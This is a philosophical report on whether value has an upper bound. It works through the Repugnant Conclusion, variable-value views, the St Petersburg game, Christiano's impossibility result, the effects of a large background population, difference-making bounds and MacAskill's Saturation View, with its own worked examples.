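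The separate claim about quality is essential because a ceiling alone doesn't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. In the running example, value depends only on x and always rises with x. If x measures total happiness, two trillion barely good lives still score slightly higher than ten billion excellent ones. To avoid this result, a view has to limit how much value the number of lives can add while letting quality count for more.

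A limit on the value of numbers does not cap value as a whole unless there is also a limit on how well one life can go. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill noted that even average utilitarianism is roughly linear in resources if a single possible person's wellbeing is. A civilisation could give everything to this person, whom he called Mr Utility Monster, and the average would rise in proportion. Parfit's limit also applies to each period separately, so a longer history can always be worth more. If a century reaches the limit at ten billion good lives, 20 billion are worth more spread over two centuries than packed into one. Parfit also refused to put any such limit on the badness of suffering, so his reasoning does not support a floor on value.

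### Variable-value views

Thomas Hurka was probably the first to answer the Repugnant Conclusion with a view on which extra people add less value as the population grows. He called such views "variable-value" in 1983. In the version that Hurka and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1989) explored, the value of a population is its average wellbeing multiplied by a function of its size that flattens out. This version ranks small populations roughly as total utilitarianism does, and very large ones almost entirely by their average wellbeing.

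Adding a happy person can therefore make the world worse by lowering the average. Ng showed why this is hard to avoid. The argument starts with 100 people at a wellbeing of 100, then adds a million people at 0.01 without affecting anyone else. If adding lives worth living never makes things worse, the result is at least as good. The second step gives all 1,000,100 people a wellbeing of 0.02. This slightly raises the total and makes everyone equal, so it seems better. But the two steps have replaced 100 excellent lives with about a million barely good ones.

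Under Theodore Sider's 1991 theory, the first step holds but the second fails. The theory ranks people with good lives from best off to worst off and gives each person's wellbeing a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. If the fraction is a half, two people at 10 are worth 10 + 5 = 15, while one at 18 and one at 1 are worth 18 + 0.5 = 18.5. The theory therefore ranks the unequal pair as better, even though it has less total wellbeing. Sider rejected the theory because of implications like this.

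Mulgan (2001), in *What's really wrong with the limited quantity view?*, argues that Parfit's argument against the Limited Quantity View fails, but that a more general objection defeats both that view and a broad range of other utilitarian views. If he is right, the problem comes from something those views share, and removing the ceiling might not be enough to solve it.

### The calibration problem

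In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) ask how quickly the value of extra people can diminish if a view is to have sensible implications for the actual world. They assume that adding someone who is very well off by today's standards, such as a professor in a rich country, doesn't make the world worse. They also assume that humanity's future is so long and prosperous that the average person in all of history is better off than the person added.

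Suppose the average person is γ times as well off as the person being added. Adding that person to a population of N lowers the average by a proportion of about (1 − 1/γ)/N, and the function of population size must rise by at least that proportion to compensate. If γ is 100 and N is 10 trillion, the function must still be rising almost in proportion to population. Because it flattens out as population grows, it must have been at least as steep at smaller populations. So 10 trillion lives at any positive level are better than 10 billion lives that are each 90 times as good. (The paper's figure is 100, slightly more than its inequality guarantees.) If γ is 2, the factor of 90 drops to just under 2.

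Spears and Stefánsson also test a theory that Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber defended in 2014. It ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person β times the weight of the person one step below, where β is slightly less than 1. Adding the professor moves about 182 million better-off people up a step, which reduces their weight. Even if these people are only 1.0001 times as well off as the professor, β has to be about 0.99999995 to avoid the conclusion that adding the professor makes things worse. With that β, 1,025,864 people at 0.01 are better than 100 people at 100. Under total utilitarianism, just over a million would be enough, so the two theories barely differ here.

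Parfit might have accepted the verdict about 100 people, since he thought greater numbers could make up for lower quality in small populations. The comparison between 10 billion and 10 trillion is more damaging because it is on the scale of his original case. One reply is that adding the professor does make a splendid history slightly worse. Another is to follow Parfit and apply the limit within each period, so that the professor doesn't lower an average that includes people in the far future. But if the value of different periods adds up, enough centuries of barely good lives will outweigh one excellent century, which is the Repugnant Conclusion spread over time.

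Philosophers can also reject the Repugnant Conclusion without putting a ceiling on all value. On a lexical view, some number of excellent lives is better than any number of barely good ones. As Fanciullo notes in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, this limits the value of the barely good lives, but the excellent ones can go on adding value. Lexical views have serious problems, though. A series of small steps connects the two kinds of life, so at some step a slight drop in quality must outweigh any gain in numbers. Parfit answered in 2016 that comparisons across differences in quality are imprecise, which lets small losses build up without a sharp break. Fanciullo replies that the lives could instead stay ecstatic but get shorter at each step. In that case, the comparisons are precise, and enough one-minute lives turn out better than the original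 population.

### The St Petersburg game

The third argument for a ceiling comes from a game that Bernoulli discussed in 1738, with utopias in place of money. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the prize is 2^n common-sense utopias. The chance of needing exactly n tosses is 1/2^n, so each value of n adds 1 to the expected number of utopias, and the total is infinite.

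On a linear view, a ticket for this game is therefore better than any guaranteed number of utopias. Yet half the time it yields only two utopias, and it yields more than a thousand only one time in 512. Since every prize is finite, the holder is certain to end up with less than the ticket's infinite expected value. A 50% chance of a ticket also has infinite expected value, so expected value can't explain why a guaranteed ticket is better.

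With the ceiling from the running example, the ticket has an expected value of about 0.86, the same as a guarantee of 2.8 utopias. A logarithmic view, which has diminishing returns but no ceiling, also gives this ticket a finite value, but if the prize for n tosses rises to 2^(2^n) utopias, the expected value is infinite again. Only a bounded function gives every game of this kind a finite expected value. Mogensen mentioned this in the symposium as another reason to accept an upper bound, and MacAskill agreed.

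A finite universe would also help. If no prize can exceed the 10^22 star systems within reach, the original ticket is worth about 74 utopias on a linear view. So the problem arises for linear views only if there is no limit to how large futures can be, or if we can't rule that out.

### Christiano's impossibility result

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, shows that the problem doesn't depend on calculating infinite averages. His proof doesn't assume that there is a value function, or even that any two gambles are comparable. It uses three conditions:

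- Antisymmetry: two gambles are never each better than the other.
- Unbounded Utilities: there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last.
- Dominance: replacing every part of a gamble with something better makes the whole gamble better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

On a linear view, prizes of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on utopias form such a sequence. A coin flip between extinction and the next prize is always better than having the current prize for certain. Now take a lottery with a 1/2 chance of extinction, a 1/4 chance of one utopia, a 1/8 chance of three, a 1/16 chance of nine, and so on. Replace each part with a coin flip between extinction and the next prize up:

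| Part of the lottery | Better replacement |
|---|---|
| 1/2 chance of extinction | 1/4 chance of extinction, 1/4 chance of one utopia |
| 1/4 chance of one utopia | 1/8 chance of extinction, 1/8 chance of three |
| 1/8 chance of three | 1/16 chance of extinction, 1/16 chance of nine |
| and so on | and so on |

In the right-hand column, the chances of extinction add up to 1/2, and there is a 1/4 chance of one utopia, a 1/8 chance of three, and so on. This is the lottery we started with, so Dominance implies that it is better than itself, which contradicts Antisymmetry.

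Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to reject Unbounded Utilities, though he admits that the principle is a claim about our preferences, so we may not be free to reject it. Another option is to treat all infinitely good gambles as incomparable, which means giving up Dominance. A person could then be indifferent to doubling the probability of every good world. A third option, ignoring small probabilities, violates Dominance even for gambles with finitely many parts.

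Several readers replied that unbounded value is harmless if extreme outcomes are improbable enough to keep every expected value finite. Christiano answered that his beliefs about the universe don't meet this condition, because the expected number of happy people diverges, as in the St Petersburg game. This is a good answer for anyone who gives some credence to universes of every size.

Still, the proof doesn't show that the ceiling is low. A function could be linear up to 10^100 star systems and flat beyond that. Such a function violates Unbounded Utilities and so avoids the contradiction, but it ranks every gamble within the affectable universe just as a linear function does. The proof also applies to outcomes that get worse without limit, as in a negative St Petersburg game, so anyone who relies on it for a ceiling has the same reason to accept a floor.

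### Recklessness and timidity

Christiano says his argument is extremely similar to one by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Their argument uses only finite prizes. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and nothing otherwise. The trade looks good, so she accepts. He keeps offering swaps, each for ten times the years at 99.9% of the previous chance. After 50,000 swaps she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is about 2 in 10^22, and she will almost certainly die at once.

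If each swap is an improvement, and better-than is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies this. A theory that avoids this conclusion but keeps transitivity is timid, because at some point it implies that an arbitrarily large gain isn't worth a tiny drop in probability. *Puzzles for some* responds to a similar chain of gambles by denying that choices have to express attitudes to expected payoffs, so someone can accept one gamble and refuse the next. This may be right about choice, but a value function still has to rank the tickets.

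Views with a ceiling are timid. In the running example, a civilisation with 100 common-sense utopias is within 10^-30 of the ceiling. Suppose it could expand to every star system within reach, 10^20 times as many, but doing so would add a one-in-10^30 risk of extinction. Under the function, it should refuse. People accept far greater risks to cross a road. A higher ceiling moves the point at which such refusals begin but doesn't remove it. Someone who believes that 100 utopias contain nearly all possible value can reply that there is almost nothing left to gain, but the example makes that belief harder to accept.

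In a 2022 defence of fanaticism, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues that theories which avoid it have worse problems. One resembles the Egyptology objection to average utilitarianism. On most bounded views, whether a gamble is better than a guarantee can depend on how much value exists in places and times the choice won't affect, including ancient Egypt.

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, argues that infinite expected values are no reason to bound value, because we can distinguish between them mathematically. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite ones of many sizes. Each is represented by a sequence of ordinary numbers, and the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω. To value the St Petersburg ticket, Ord adds up the contributions to its expected value from prizes of up to 1, up to 2, up to 3, and so on. This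 gives the sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, which is the base-2 logarithm of 1, 2, 3, … rounded down. The ticket is therefore worth the base-2 logarithm of ω, rounded down. A 50% chance of getting a ticket is worth half as much, as it should be.

Ord's main objection to bounded value is that it changes our verdicts about finite cases to solve a problem about infinite ones. A ceiling rules out, for example, the belief that an extra happy life is worth the same however many others there are. The objection is fair against anyone whose only reason for a ceiling is the St Petersburg game. But Ord's method has problems too. A ticket to the game is still worth more than any prize it can yield, so a person should be willing to trade a guaranteed infinite good of equal value for it, even though they would be certain to regret the trade. Ord's best guess is that we have to give up the principle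 that forbids this. Since Christiano's proof doesn't depend on which numbers represent value, Ord's ranking must also violate Dominance for some infinite gambles.

Ord accepts that his theory is fanatical. He suspects that any solution lies in limits on how demanding morality can be, so that people may sometimes choose an option that isn't the best. Such limits could excuse someone who turns down MacAskill's 10% gamble. They would not support the judgement that common-sense utopia already contains much of the value there could be, because that judgement is about which futures are better, regardless of what people may choose.

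## Whether the ceiling is on the universe or on humanity's contribution

Someone who thinks common-sense utopia has much of the value there could be must also decide what the ceiling applies to. A whole-universe bound limits the value of everything that exists, including past lives, wild animals and any alien civilisations. A difference-making bound limits how much better humanity can make the universe than it would otherwise be. In the running example the two bounds are the same, because extinction leaves an empty universe with a value of 0.

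### The argument from a large universe

According to leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny fraction of the whole, which may be infinite. Forethought infers that vast numbers of alien civilisations very likely exist, so humanity can change the total value of the universe only slightly. Because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, each galaxy that humanity fills would add about as much value as the one before, even if value levels off as the total grows. Someone who thinks the value of the whole universe is bounded should then rank humanity's options much as a total utilitarian does, and common-sense utopia is again worth almost nothing compared with the best feasible future.

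Tarsney and Thomas note that astronomers have detected no positive curvature in the observable universe, which implies that the whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we could reach. More than 99% of any life elsewhere should therefore be beyond our influence, though they take no position on whether any exists. Past life on Earth is more certain. They estimate that about 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have already lived, assuming that 100 billion were alive at any given time since the dinosaurs died out and that a tenth were replaced each year.

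### What Tarsney and Thomas proved

Their paper contains several theorems about how a large background population affects the ranking of outcomes. The background is the minimum number of individuals at each level of wellbeing who will exist whatever we choose. A view converges to a second view if, whenever the second ranks one population above another, the first ranks them the same way once the background is large enough. How large it must be can depend on the populations compared.

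As the background population grows, average utilitarianism converges to a critical-level view whose critical level, c, is the background's average wellbeing. Adding n people to a background of Z people changes the overall average by D/(n + Z), where D is the sum of the differences between each new person's wellbeing and c. If Z is much larger than n, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so average utilitarianism ranks the options by D alone.

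A background population does not have to be enormous to change which option an average utilitarian prefers. In a case adapted from the paper, ten billion people have a wellbeing of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create a trillion more people at 1.5. With no background population, an average utilitarian prefers the first option, which gives an average of 2 rather than about 1.495. But if 3.5 billion other people exist with an average wellbeing of zero, the averages are about 1.48 and 1.49, so the average utilitarian prefers the second.

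Variable-value views converge to the same critical-level view. There is no general formula for how large the background must be for these views, because their function of population size could stay nearly linear up to any size. Views that subtract a penalty for inequality also converge to additive views, provided the background's distribution of wellbeing is fixed and the penalty varies smoothly with the distribution.

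Asheim and Zuber's rank-based view is an exception. It converges to a view that gives absolute priority to the worst off. Adding one excellent life, only slightly worse than the best in the background population, can then make the outcome so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and find it crazy.

The theorems are about outcomes that are certain. For gambles, the paper works through one case, an average utilitarian who maximises expected average wellbeing. Ten billion people are alive, and there is a 50% chance that 10^17 people with a wellbeing of 2 will follow them. With no background population, lowering everyone's present wellbeing from 1.5 to 1 is justified only if it reduces the risk of losing that future by at least 25 percentage points. With a background of 10^13 individuals at an average wellbeing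 of zero, the required reduction is about 0.0125 points, and with 10^20 it is about 0.0000025, almost exactly what the critical-level view requires.

These results don't establish Forethought's argument for the bounded functions in the running example. Those functions differ from a linear view only in how they rank gambles, and whether a large background makes the rankings converge depends on the function.

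### Testing the argument

The calculations in this part are this report's own. Let B be the net value that exists elsewhere and x the amount humanity adds, both measured in star systems' worth of good. If the bound applies to the whole universe and f is the value function, humanity's contribution is worth f(B + x) − f(B).

The first example, f(X) = X/(X + k), reaches half its ceiling when X equals k. The contribution is worth kx/((B + k)(B + x + k)). Apart from a constant factor, this is x/(x + B + k), the original curve with its halfway point moved from k to B + k. If k is 1 and B is 10^24, the halfway point is at about 10^24 star systems, a hundred times as many as humanity could fill. The curve is therefore almost straight over the range humanity could fill, as Forethought says.

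The running example's function, f(X) = 1 − 2^(−X), gives a different result. Humanity's contribution is worth 2^(−B)(1 − 2^(−x)), so the background multiplies the value of everything humanity could do by the same tiny factor, which doesn't change how any gamble compares with the alternatives. One common-sense utopia is still worth half as much as the best feasible future, whether the rest of the universe is empty or contains a trillion trillion utopias.

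The table shows the amount of resources humanity must put to ideal use to get half the value of the best feasible future. On a linear view, that amount is always 50% of what is accessible.

| Value elsewhere (B) | With X/(X + 1) | With 1 − 2^(−X) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one star system | one star system |
| 10^20 | about 1% of accessible resources | one star system |
| 10^22 | a third | one star system |
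| 10^24 | 49.8% | one star system |

The argument fails because even a small part of the universe's total can cover a stretch of the curve where the slope changes a lot, and such a stretch isn't close to straight. With the first function, the slope changes more gradually as the total grows. With the second, it halves with every extra star system, whether the total is zero or 10^24. Among continuous increasing functions, only exponential curves and straight lines give the same ranking of our gambles whatever the known background. Curves that approach their ceiling even faster, such as 1 − 2^(−X²), bend more sharply as the background grows, so they get further from a linear view.

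Forethought's 2026 paper on existential risk repeats the large-background argument and uses the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, as its example of a bounded function. When X is large and positive, tanh X is very close to 1 − 2e^(−2X), which has the same form as the second function. So the argument fails for the paper's example if the rest of the universe is known to contain a large net amount of good.

If the ceiling is on the value of the universe, and the universe already contains infinite net value, it has reached the ceiling and nothing we do can raise it. Tarsney and Thomas face a similar problem with averages. They suggest that an average utilitarian who can affect only a finite part of an infinite world should use the critical-level view that applies in the limit. The same approach here gives a linear ranking when the ceiling is on the universe and the original curve when it is on humanity's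 contribution.

#### Losses and bad backgrounds

Forethought adds that someone with a bounded view would care much more about losses than about gains, even with a large background. Suppose humanity subtracts y from the total instead of adding it, and the total stays positive. With the first function, the loss outweighs an equal gain by a factor of (B + k + y)/(B + k − y), which is only 1.02 if y is 1% of B + k. With the second function, the factor is 2^y, which is 2 for one star system and 1,024 for ten. Equal gains and losses matter equally on a linear view, so a view that is nearly linear over some range can't also give much more weight to losses over that range. With the first function, losses can matter much more than gains only if humanity could do harm on the scale of everything good elsewhere.

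All of this assumes that the rest of the universe is good on balance. Tarsney and Thomas think that if most of the beings there are small animals with short lives, average wellbeing is probably slightly negative. If most belong to advanced alien civilisations, the average could be anything.

If the floor mirrors the ceiling, a bad background reverses the diminishing returns. Until the total reaches zero, each star system of good adds more value than the last, and each star system of bad subtracts less. With the second function and B at −20, a 0.1% chance of adding ten star systems of good is worth taking despite a 99.9% chance of adding ten of bad. With the first function, the effect is slight as long as humanity's contribution is small compared with the background. Without a floor, the running example's function is a straight line below zero, so the view is exactly linear about anything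 that leaves the total negative.

Forethought's conclusion can still hold if we don't know whether the universe is good or bad. Suppose B is equally likely to be anywhere between −M and M, where M is far larger than anything humanity could add. With the exponential ceiling and floor, nearly all of these universes are so good or so bad that our contribution makes no noticeable difference. Our contribution matters only if it moves the total from below zero to above zero, which raises the value from about −1 to about 1. The chance of that is x/(2M), so the expected contribution is about x/M, which is linear in x.

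So even a view with the exponential curve could be linear in practice, but only because we are uncertain whether the total is positive or negative. The calculation also assumes that how things go here is unrelated to how they go elsewhere, which is doubtful if civilisations tend to face the same dangers.

### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

A bound on the value of the whole universe faces the same Egyptology objection as average utilitarianism. Forethought thinks it absurd that the value of ancient societies or alien civilisations could affect what it is best to do today. With X/(X + 1), a guaranteed utopia is better than a one-in-four chance of ten utopias if the rest of the universe contains less than four utopias' worth of value, and worse if it contains more. In principle, a revised estimate of how happy people were in the Bronze Age could reverse the ranking. About 100,000 utopias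 elsewhere would make even the 0.001% gamble on the best feasible future better than a guaranteed utopia.

The exponential function avoids this when the background is known, but not when the background is uncertain and correlated with our own prospects, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. The table follows the version of the argument in Russell (2021), *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, with numbers chosen for the running example. Each entry is a number of common-sense utopias, and each column is one of three ways the world might turn out.

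| | 60% chance | 30% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large prize here | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Small prize here | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy, whatever we do | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Without the distant galaxy, the large prize has an expected value of about 0.60 and the small one about 0.26. With the galaxy, the large prize gives a 60% chance of 13 utopias in total, which is still worth about 0.60, while the small prize gives a 90% chance of three, worth about 0.79. The galaxy reverses the ranking even though nobody here can affect the galaxy, and making the large prize larger would not restore the original ranking.

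A defender of the ceiling could reply that a ceiling should work this way, because the larger good arrives only when the universe is already doing well, and it is better to add value where there is little of it. This position is coherent, but it means choosing a 30% chance of a smaller good over a 60% chance of a larger one because of people we will never meet.

A completely general principle of separability has problems too. Russell shows that it conflicts with stochastic dominance, a much less controversial principle. Stochastic dominance says that one option is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some level.

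Suppose the prizes in the St Petersburg game are 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives instead of utopias. Two poorer games have the same chances, but each prize is one life smaller, so the original dominates both. By separability, two copies of the original, one here and one in a distant galaxy, should be better than the two poorer games in the same places.

But an extra coin flip can link the games so that two poorer games together always create exactly as many lives as two copies of the original, without changing either poorer game's probabilities. On heads, the first poorer game creates one life, and the second creates one less than twice the number the original creates. On tails, they swap.

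If only the number of happy lives matters, either separability or stochastic dominance must fail for infinite gambles like these. Linear views satisfy both when a gamble has finitely many outcomes, which is enough for the distant-galaxy example. Russell finds that restricted forms of separability can still support an argument for fanaticism when combined with stronger assumptions. The proof therefore weakens the case for separability as a universal rule, but it is still just as odd that Egypt should matter.

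#### Leaving out the background

We could try ignoring whatever our actions can't affect and apply the value function only to our future. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also set people with the same values against each other. Their example uses average utilitarians who count only people in the present and future:

- An early agent creates either one person with a wellbeing of 0, who will soon die, or one with a wellbeing of −1, who will live later.
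- A later agent then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

If the person at 0 has already lived and died, the later agent creates the one person at 6, since 6 is a higher average than 5. The average is then 3 from the early agent's position. If the person at −1 is alive, the later agent creates the three at 5, for an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5. The early agent therefore creates the person at −1. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, even though they have the same values and know all the facts.

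Ignoring the past wouldn't remove the background population, because most of our choices barely affect how many wild animals will live at each level of wellbeing over the next century. Those animals may include 10^13 mammals.

If we count the background, other people can manipulate us by changing it. Tarsney and Thomas imagine a Milky Way full of average utilitarians and an Andromeda galaxy full of total utilitarians. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of tiny animals with bland lives and send us proof. The average wellbeing of our background would then be close to zero, and we would choose almost as total utilitarians do. A less drastic change is to make the dependence on the background more local, as the Saturation View does by giving each kind of experience its own ceiling.

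### A ceiling on the difference we make

A difference-making bound applies the function to humanity's contribution alone, so a contribution of size x is worth f(x) however much value, B, exists elsewhere. Forethought compares humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On this kind of view, only what happens inside our bubble matters, however many others there are. A low ceiling therefore still limits how much our contribution can be worth in practice, and aliens we can't affect don't change the ranking of futures.

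The cost is that such a view can violate stochastic dominance. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, have an example called Swap and Sweeten. A fair coin decides how good the universe will be under each option:

| Total value | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Steady | 20 | 10 |
| Swapped | 10 | 20 + s |

Here s is a small bonus. Steady gives an even chance of a total of 10 or 20, while Swapped gives an even chance of 10 or a little more than 20, so Swapped stochastically dominates Steady. Without the bonus, the two options would have the same chances of the same totals and would differ only in which side of the coin goes with which total. Adding the bonus can only improve Swapped.

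The differences from doing nothing are quite unlike the totals. Steady adds 10 on either side of the coin, but Swapped adds nothing on heads and 20 + s on tails. Suppose a difference of d is worth d/(d + 10). Then the expected value of Steady is 0.5, and that of Swapped is half of (20 + s)/(30 + s). The second is always below 0.5, so Steady is better on this view however large the bonus s is.

Greaves and colleagues use the example against anyone who is averse to risk in the difference they make, and Forethought points out that a ceiling on the difference is a form of that aversion. The problem is milder without a ceiling. If value is the square root of the difference, Steady is better only when the bonus is less than 20. (The 2022 version of the paper gives this limit as 2.5, but its table implies 20.) A high ceiling also makes the problem milder. With d/(d + 1,000), Steady is better only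 when the bonus is less than about 0.2. But a view with a high ceiling is close to linear over small enough contributions. The violation is much worse for the low ceilings that fit people's intuitions about common-sense utopia.

The same preferences can also lead a group to a result that is certain to be worse. In another of the paper's examples, two people, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe and a risky intervention. The safe one saves two lives but does a small amount of harm. The risky one saves either four lives or none, and if both people choose it, exactly one of them will succeed. Two risky interventions therefore save four lives for certain, while two safe ones also save four but do harm twice. If each person values a difference of d lives at d/(d + 2), each prefers the safe option as long as its harm is less bad than losing one life. They could then do little more than half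 the good that was possible, even though both know what two risky interventions would achieve.

Greaves and colleagues conclude only that such preferences can't be purely benevolent, and they leave open that something else could justify them, such as wanting one's life to be meaningful. This makes a difference-making bound hard to defend as an account of which futures are better. Someone might reasonably want to be sure that humanity achieves something, but that is a different concern from how good the universe is.

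It is also unclear whose contribution should count towards the ceiling. If the ceiling covers everything humanity has ever contributed, the wellbeing of the ancient Egyptians counts towards it, and Egyptology becomes relevant again unless the curve is exponential. If it covers only what we do from now on, each generation has its own ceiling. Successive generations could then make the same mistake as Rio and Renzo, each choosing the safe option when a series of independent risks would almost certainly have done more good.

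## A ceiling for each kind of experience

Under a single ceiling on total value, all good things count toward the same limit. William MacAskill and Christian Tarsney have developed a theory, the Saturation View, in which each kind of experience has its own limit. The value of an experience depends on how good it is for whoever has it and on how many similar experiences exist. Near-duplicates add less and less value, and their combined value never exceeds the limit. MacAskill presented the theory in a draft paper, Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). He expects the finished version, which Tarsney will co-author, to differ in several ways.

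### Variety and Homogeneity

The draft compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, almost all of them different, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but almost every established theory of population ethics ranks Homogeneity higher because it has more total wellbeing, a higher average and no inequality.

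Two principles together imply this ranking. Pareto is the principle that a world gets better if some people become better off and nobody becomes worse off. Anonymity is the principle that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing. Raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off person improves the world, by Pareto. The new world has the same levels of wellbeing as Homogeneity, so the two are equally good, by Anonymity. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety. MacAskill avoids this conclusion by restricting both principles to comparisons in which the types of experience stay the same.

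He accepts that variety is useful for exploration and as a hedge against mistakes about what is good, but argues that it also matters in itself. One of his arguments is that most people offered an extremely long life would choose a wide range of wonderful experiences over the best one repeated forever, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. Another is that the first *David* was worth more than any replica of it, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth.

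In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (2026), Paolo Lammens replied that nobody can really imagine endless repetition without boredom, so people count variety twice, once in the wellbeing of the person enjoying it and again as a separate value. This objection is a serious problem for the argument about a single life but has less force against the example of *David*. That example, however, is about objects and achievements, and someone who thinks only wellbeing matters can say that the first statue was better because more people gained from it.

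### From experiences to a number

The draft builds the value of a world in four steps:

1. **Types.** Each experience has a type, which depends on features such as its emotional tone, its complexity and what it represents. How good the experience is isn't part of its type. A distance d(t, s) says how unlike two types t and s are, and a measure μ gives the size of each region in the space of types.
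2. **Intensity.** A good experience of type t with wellbeing u adds u to the intensity at t, and less at similar types. Its contribution at s is u × κ(d(t, s)/R(u)). Here R(u) is the experience's reach, and κ falls from 1 at its own type to 0 at the edge of that reach. Adding up these contributions gives the positive intensity I⁺(s).
3. **Illumination.** A function φ converts intensity into a number between 0 and 1. It rises more and more slowly, and approaches 1 without a limit on how much intensity there can be.
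4. **Sum.** C(s) is the value available at s when it is fully lit. Bad experiences go through the same steps separately, which gives a negative intensity I⁻(s).

The value of the world is then

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s).

MacAskill compares the space of experience types to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lights. Each good experience sends current to the lights near its hue, and each extra unit of current adds less brightness than the last.

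A limit on the value of each kind of experience doesn't guarantee a limit on total value. If there were infinitely many separate kinds, each with a limit of 1, total value would have no limit. The draft therefore assumes that C adds up to a finite amount over the whole space. It also requires that copies of a single type, however many, always leave some fixed amount of the possible value unrealized.

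### A million copies against a varied population

The draft's simplest model has nine types in a three-by-three grid, with φ(x) = x/(x + 1). The middle cell is for experiences that are barely good or barely bad. A life of any other type spreads its wellbeing equally over its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. Copies of one type can add wellbeing to at most six cells, so their total value stays below 6 however many there are. A world with a variety of types can approach a value of 9.

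Suppose a million people live identical blissful lives with a wellbeing of 10 each, and their type is in the middle of one side of the grid. Each of the six cells within reach gets an intensity of about 1.7 million, and the population is worth just under 6. Then take eight people with a wellbeing of 9 each, one of every type except the one at the center of the grid. The corner cells get an intensity of 5.25, the side cells 9 and the center cell 15, so these eight people have a total value of about 7.9, more than the million slightly happier people.

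MacAskill proposes soft saturation to avoid that result. On this view, value stays roughly proportional to wellbeing until the number of similar experiences becomes large. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* (May 2026), he stresses that a second copy of a blissful life adds almost as much value as the first. A life that differs from the first only in the colour of a background object counts in the same way as an exact copy.

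A slightly larger example, not from the draft, shows how much depends on where saturation sets in. There are 1,000 types, so far apart that no life counts toward more than one, and each has a ceiling of 1. The curve is φ(x) = x/(x + k), so a type reaches half its ceiling when its total wellbeing is k. One population is the same million copies, each with a wellbeing of 10. The other also has a million people, 1,000 of each type, each with a wellbeing of 9.

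| Blissful lives that bring a type to half its ceiling | Value of a million copies | Value of the varied population |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 474 |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 billion | 0.000010 | 0.000009 |

The ranking switches at about nine million lives, above which the copies are better, at first only slightly. The later saturation sets in, the closer their lead comes to the 11% they would have on a linear view.

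The example treats whole lives as the basic units. MacAskill leans towards counting experiences instead, which makes the contrast smaller. One reader of Forethought's newsletter imagined copying a single life that contains friendship, romance, athletics, scholarship and art. A million copies of that life would still include many kinds of experience, so the loss from copying depends on how varied the original life is.

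### Filling the universe with copies

On a linear view, a universe filled with copies of the most efficient experience is about as good as a future can be. A single ceiling on the total gives no reason to object to it either. In the running example, that universe and a varied one both score just under 1, and the universe of copies scores slightly higher if the copies are slightly happier.

On the Saturation View, the copies can never be worth more than the part of the space that one type can cover. MacAskill wants this part to be tiny, because he thinks getting close to the upper bound would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If each form contributes equally, a universe of copies has at most one part in 10^24 of the possible value.

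Soft saturation could undo much of this in practice. To show how the view can agree with total utilitarianism in normal situations, the draft uses an example in which a type needs trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas, or about 10^36, to get past half its ceiling. Common-sense utopias around all 10^22 stars would contain 10^33 people at a time. If those people were all identical, one more copy would still be worth 99.8% as much as the first on the x/(x + k) curve, and their type would reach half its ceiling only after a thousand generations. Digital minds could reach that point sooner. But Forethought's newsletter summary of *The Saturation View* describes near-duplicates as losing value after millions of copies. A figure that low makes the case against copying strong but conflicts with ordinary judgements about helping people whose lives are alike. If the figure is raised enough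 to avoid that conflict, the view gives little reason to avoid copying on any scale we are likely to reach.

The Saturation View doesn't support the intuition that common-sense utopia already has much of all possible value. If its hundred billion people each had a new kind of experience every second for a century, and no two people ever had the same kind, they would reach only about 0.03% of 10^24 types, and one instance of each would realise very little of that type's possible value. MacAskill accepts that the best futures are a very narrow target. A future with a wide range of joyful, human-inspired lives, but no alien-like or AI-like ones, could still miss most possible value. In the terms of Forethought's earlier essay, the view is fussy even though it has a ceiling.

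### Better for no one

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks Homogeneity is obviously better, because moving to Variety makes some people's lives worse and, as he wrote in a comment on Forethought's newsletter, "absolutely no one benefits from this variety". He cited Nick Bostrom's remark that we should ask how good a utopia is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

MacAskill gave two replies. First, to say that variety has value is to make a claim about the pattern of value in the world, not about what each person gains. Second, a strict Pareto principle would also rule out any value in nature, art or knowledge beyond what they do for people. The second point is true, but it won't persuade someone who already thinks that nothing matters unless it is good for somebody.

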